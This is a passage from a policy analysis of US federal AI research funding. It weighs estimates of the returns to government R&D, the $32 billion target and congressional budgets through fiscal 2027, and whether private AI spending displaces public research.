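Evidence of what additional spending has achieved makes a stronger case for public research. In *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023, revised December 2025), Fieldhouse and Mertens examined research funding at the Defense Department, the Energy Department, NASA, NIH and NSF from 1947 to 2019. They read budget documents, committee reports and newspapers to find out why Congress made each of 257 large funding changes. They excluded 46 that responded to short-term economic conditions, such as stimulus spending in a recession, because the economy would have been changing in those years anyway.

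They then tracked productivity in the business sector for 15 years after each remaining change. Their measure, total factor productivity, is the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital do not explain. Productivity barely changed for several years after an increase in nondefense research funding. It then rose gradually, and the gain became statistically clear after 8 to 15 years. Patents and science doctorates also increased.

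To turn this into a rate of return, Fieldhouse and Mertens treated past R&D as a stock of capital that loses about 16 percent of its value each year. They removed the effect of roads, schools and other public infrastructure, which also expanded after research funding rose. They estimated that a 1 percent increase in government R&D capital then raises productivity by about 0.11 percent. The stock is worth about 6 percent of GDP, so 1 percent of it is 0.06 percent of GDP:

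Annual return = 0.11 ÷ 0.06 ≈ 1.8, or about 180 percent

An extra dollar of R&D capital adds roughly $1.80 to output each year, before depreciation. Estimates of this return range from 140 to 210 percent, depending on the method. Fieldhouse and Mertens reported 150 to 300 percent in the first version of *The Returns to Government R&D*, so the revision removed the highest figures but left the returns very large. For comparison, they cite a Congressional Budget Office estimate of 12.4 percent for public infrastructure.

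The results for defense research were inconclusive, with estimates ranging from negative to positive and margins of error too wide to show whether there was any effect. Secrecy may limit spillovers, and defense money goes more to development, but the benefits may also take longer than 15 years to appear. Fieldhouse and Mertens cite other work that found positive spillovers from defense R&D across several rich countries. Their own result does not prove that defense research has no civilian value.

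Their results for NASA are harder to reconcile with Kantor and Whalley's. Using only changes in NASA's funding, Fieldhouse and Mertens found that national productivity rose about as much as it did after nondefense increases in general. This may be because they measured the whole business sector, where benefits could appear far from the contractors' factories. Alternatively, their controls may not have fully removed other influences on national productivity in the 1960s. Kantor and Whalley's comparison between places is better protected against that problem but covers a smaller part of the economy.

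The estimated returns remained similarly high when NASA's funding was left out, but the margin of error was much wider, and in the versions that estimated defense and nondefense effects together, it was too wide to rule out zero. Leaving out the late 1950s and early 1960s also made the results less certain. Congress changed research budgets sharply during the space race, which makes the effects easier to measure.

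Productivity growth was about one percentage point a year slower from 1970 to 1989 than from 1947 to 1969. Fieldhouse and Mertens attribute a fifth to a quarter of that slowdown to slower growth in nondefense government R&D. This is the best evidence against Ricón's reassuring account, but it does not show that the 1964 level was right.

High returns can justify more research spending regardless of how much was spent in the past. If another dollar of research adds more to the economy than it would elsewhere, the government is spending too little on research, even if spending is already at a record high. If the return were poor, a fall of two thirds since 1964 would be no reason to spend more.

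The return should fall as spending grows. In the formula above, doubling R&D capital relative to GDP cuts the return in half, to about 90 percent. That is still far above the figure for infrastructure, so a large increase could still be justified. But this does not show that the government could double one field's budget every year and get the same results, especially if researchers are scarce. Fieldhouse and Mertens also did not estimate a return for AI research. Their evidence supports the commission's general call for more nondefense research much better than it supports $32 billion a year for AI.

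## Private AI spending and what Congress funded after 2021

Congress never adopted the commission's funding schedule for AI research. The commission closed in October 2021, but advocates kept using its $32 billion figure for at least three more years. Over the same period, federal funding fell further behind the schedule, and private spending on AI grew to many times the federal amount.

### Later endorsements of the $32 billion target

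Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) to carry on the commission's work. In January 2024 SCSP repeated both of the commission's targets. It gave the government until 2030 to raise federal R&D to 1 percent of GDP, but kept fiscal 2026 as the deadline for the AI funding. Agencies were then spending about $3 billion a year on AI research, so they would have had to raise that to $8 billion at once and keep doubling it from there.

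SCSP emphasized the Moon program much more than the commission had. It put Apollo's cost at $257 billion in today's dollars over 13 years, or about $20 billion a year, and called for "moon-sized investments in R&D". The AI target was well above Apollo's average annual cost, but it would have taken a much smaller share of the economy, which had grown much larger since then.

In May 2024 the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, four senators led by majority leader Chuck Schumer, published a roadmap for AI policy. It urged Congress to reach the commission's figure of at least $32 billion a year for nondefense "AI innovation" as soon as possible. Ambrose (2024), in *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes ‘Emergency’ R&D Surge*, reported that Schumer expected to seek a similar amount for defense.

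Congress had capped ordinary spending for fiscal 2024 and 2025, so the senators proposed emergency appropriations, which fall outside such caps. Schumer had helped pass similar funding for the chip industry in 2022, but Congress did not fund the AI proposal. Official figures for fiscal 2025 show about $105 million in supplemental funding for research mainly about AI, of which $100 million went to the Defense Department.

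The roadmap also broadened the target beyond research, which was all the commission had meant it to cover. The senators' priorities for the emergency money included election security grants, new computer systems for the agency that enforces export controls, and overdue repairs at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These may all deserve funding, but the commission's argument for AI research does not support them.

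Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* described civil society groups' reactions to the roadmap as almost uniformly negative. The main complaint was that the senators offered public money without binding rules for AI companies. *Senate AI Roadmap Fails to Recognize or Address AI Harms* (2024), a statement from the privacy group EPIC, contrasted the $32 billion with the shortage of serious proposals on safety. In Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024), a coalition of advocacy groups objected that the senators had prepared the roadmap in closed forums where 41 percent of participants had ties to the technology industry.

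Most of this criticism is an argument for regulation and doesn't settle whether research is short of money. Congress could have both passed rules and funded research. The roadmap proposed money for testing AI systems and for the US AI Safety Institute, so some of the spending would have gone to the problems the critics raised.

### The shortfall in the CHIPS and Science Act

SCSP and the senators both wanted Congress to start by funding research it had already authorized in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The act provided money directly for the semiconductor industry, but for most research agencies it only set amounts that Congress could later choose to appropriate. Congress then appropriated much less. SCSP estimated the gap at $7 billion for fiscal 2024.

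The roadmap listed several underfunded programs that mattered for AI: the Energy Department's advanced computing research, its microelectronics programs, and NSF's Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships. That directorate helps turn research into products, which makes it the closest thing Congress created to the commission's proposed National Technology Foundation.

Even full funding, an extra $7 billion, would have closed only about 7 percent of the $95 billion gap between 2022 spending and the 1 percent target.

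### Actual funding against the schedule

The White House reports AI research funding to Congress each year in a budget supplement. The latest is the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). Its totals include Defense Department funding, so the table below subtracts that funding, including DARPA's, to match the commission's target. "Core" research is work whose main subject is AI.

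| Fiscal year | Commission's schedule | Nondefense AI research | Core research only | Total as a share of the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (actual) | $8 billion | $3.1 billion | $1.6 billion | 39% |
| 2025 (estimate) | $16 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.6 billion | 21% |
| 2026 (request) | $32 billion | $2.2 billion | $1.3 billion | 7% |

Federal AI funding grew after the commission reported. It rose from $1 billion in fiscal 2020 to $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, or about 27 percent a year, close to the pace the president's science advisers had proposed at the time. Some of that growth may reflect changes in what agencies counted.

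### How agencies decide what counts as AI research

NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research, collects two figures for AI research funding from each agency. Core AI covers subjects such as machine learning, machine vision and security flaws specific to AI systems. The "crosscut" covers work that advances AI but has another main subject, such as robotics or the analysis of large datasets. Agencies estimate how much of that work to count, and their estimates affect the total substantially because the crosscut made up just over half of the nondefense total for fiscal 2025. NIH alone reported $976 million of it, mostly for managing and analyzing data.

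The total for a given year also changes between reports. For fiscal 2024, NITRD reported $3.0 billion enacted by Congress across all agencies, while the 2026 supplement lists $3.9 billion in actual funding. The figure for the Energy Department's core AI research rose from $158 million to $292 million between the two counts. Agencies often fund more computing research than they planned, according to the supplement, but some of the increase could come from relabeling.

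Even NITRD's description of its AI figures as "nondefense" is unreliable. The core AI part of its $3.3 billion request for fiscal 2025 equals the all-agency total in the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024), which includes $547 million for the Defense Department and DARPA. The nondefense request was therefore at most $2.8 billion. Later estimates of actual funding happen to put the nondefense total for that year at $3.3 billion, so the figure from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) is about right.

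In a September 2024 follow-up, SCSP complained that agencies do not report their AI spending in a standard or timely way. Its own definition of nondefense AI research, given that January, was broader than the government's and could include the technologies underlying AI and science that uses AI. As more laboratories adopt AI tools, agencies could move toward $32 billion under that definition without starting any new research on AI itself.

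### The budgets for fiscal 2026 and 2027

The Trump administration's request for fiscal 2026 would have cut nondefense AI research by about a third, although the administration had said it wanted to protect the field. Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) reported that the request would keep NSF's funding for AI and quantum research at current levels while cutting more than half of the agency's budget. In the supplement, however, NSF's core AI research falls from $549 million to $412 million, and its crosscut falls from $341 million to $105 million. Cuts to other fields would also have reduced AI research, because so much of it takes place within those fields.

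Congress rejected most of the cut to NSF. ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* puts the agency's fiscal 2026 appropriation at $8.75 billion, against a request of $3.9 billion. Actual AI funding for 2026 is therefore probably well above the $2.2 billion in the table. If it matched the 2025 level, it would be about a tenth of the commission's target.

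For fiscal 2027 the administration again asked for about $4 billion for NSF, but it wanted more for some AI programs. Buntz (2026), in *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*, reported that it requested $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers and a 10 percent cut to nondefense R&D. Funding for NIST's AI work would rise from $56 million to $73 million, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026).

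In July 2026 the White House also pledged $5 billion for AI in science. Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026) reported that the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, whose combined research funding was due to fall in 2027. The pledge would shift money toward AI within a shrinking total, whereas the commission wanted both AI funding and the total to grow. Even if agencies spent all $5 billion in one year, it would be less than a sixth of the commission's $32 billion annual target.

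### What the private figures measure

The growth of private spending is the strongest objection to comparing AI with the space race. In 1964 the government paid for most American research, and no company would have paid to send people to the Moon. Companies now pay for most research and for nearly all of the most advanced AI models. A fall in the federal share is less alarming when companies are doing the work, as they are in AI.

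Reason's *Senate's AI Roadmap Released* raised this objection to the $32 billion, citing a Goldman Sachs projection that private spending on AI could reach $200 billion by 2025. The table below shows that the most common figures measure quite different things.

| Amount | Year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $80.5 billion | 2018 | Spending by five technology companies, which the commission called AI R&D but which was probably their R&D of every kind |
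| $109 billion | 2024 | Private investment in AI in the United States |
| About $700 billion a year | 2026 | R&D of every kind by American companies |

The $109 billion figure comes from CSIS and matches a count in Stanford University's AI Index of the money investors put into AI companies. It leaves out what established companies such as Google spend from their own revenue, and it includes money that start-ups may spend on sales staff or office space, so actual private spending on AI research could be higher or lower. The $700 billion figure is the most recent of the three but covers everything from drugs to cars.

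None of these amounts can be compared directly with the government's $3.3 billion. Total private AI spending is certainly many times larger, but that alone does not show whether companies are paying for the research the commission thought they would neglect.

### Whether private research replaces public research

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, discussed the growth of private research in a July 2026 report that updates *Science: The Endless Frontier*, Vannevar Bush's 1945 case for federal support of basic research. In *Science*, Kratsios (2026) welcomes that growth, saying it has "made the pie bigger for everybody", and asks the government to adjust its own contribution.

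Kratsios argues that the division of labor Bush described no longer holds. Bush expected universities to do basic research and companies to develop products from it. Companies now rival universities in the amount of basic research they perform and the federal government in the amount they fund. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, came from a corporate laboratory. In some fields, Kratsios writes, companies invest on a scale that federal agencies cannot match.

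His proposals are mostly about how to spend federal money. He wants agencies to back individual scientists for longer, let single reviewers rescue unusual proposals, and open national laboratories to companies. He also cites Apollo as an example of how government can organize work too large for any one institution. Using Apollo this way avoids the main weakness of the 1964 comparison, which is treating the budget of the time as a standard, but it gives no guidance on how much to spend.

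CSIS argues that public research leads to more private research, because companies build on early ideas that public money paid for. It points out that federal agencies supported work on neural networks and language processing for decades before companies turned them into products. This history is good evidence that companies did not create modern AI alone, but it is weaker evidence about the present, when companies fund a good deal of basic AI research themselves.

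CSIS's argument from spillovers is more useful, because it holds no matter how much companies spend. CSIS lists interpretability (the study of how AI models arrive at their outputs), cybersecurity and privacy as subjects that firms are likely to underfund. Kratsios agrees that private capital neglects some valuable research, especially when the returns are slow and widely spread. He and CSIS disagree about how much AI research fits that description.

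Companies pay for some of this work. The leading AI developers have interpretability teams, and companies that sell AI lose customers if their systems are insecure. CSIS's argument therefore depends on companies doing too little, but it does not estimate how much more the country needs. Without an estimate, the argument supports public funding for these subjects but cannot justify $32 billion or any other total. CSIS concedes that the commission's target may no longer be feasible.

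Current budgets for such work are small enough that a large percentage increase would cost little. The fiscal 2027 request would give $27 million to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities and security flaws. That is more than double the center's previous budget and less than a thousandth of $32 billion.

Public money could also displace private research if both compete for the same few experts, and Goolsbee's evidence on scientists' pay makes this plausible. The risk is greatest if the government tries to build its own frontier models. It is smaller if agencies train new researchers or give universities access to computing, because company spending has done little to meet those needs and may have made them worse by raising salaries.

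### Whether the money would flow back to large technology companies

Research grants increasingly pay for computing, and a few companies sell most of it. Kak and Myers West direct the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. Responding to the Senate roadmap, they warned that the $32 billion could further concentrate power in the companies that supply AI infrastructure, and they wanted assurances that it would not. Friends of the Earth and its partners likewise asked Congress to ensure that public money served the public rather than enriching the industry.

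The objection is stronger against the commission, whose members included executives of four cloud companies. A university that won one of the AI grants it proposed might well have spent part of the money renting computers from one of those companies. The faster Congress raised the budget, the more of it would probably have gone to cloud providers, because agencies can buy computing sooner than they can find new researchers.

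Horvitz and Moore abstained on the chapter about AI research, but their employers could still have benefited from it. The commission assigned so little of the $32 billion to specific programs that it is impossible to say how much the employers would have gained.

The government can reasonably pay companies for this work, as NASA did when it relied on contractors to reach the Moon. The concern with AI is that the suppliers are also the leading developers, so public grants could strengthen the companies whose dominance the commission wanted universities to offset. Government-owned machines, such as the supercomputers in the fiscal 2027 request, would reduce dependence on those companies, although the government would still have to buy chips from private suppliers.
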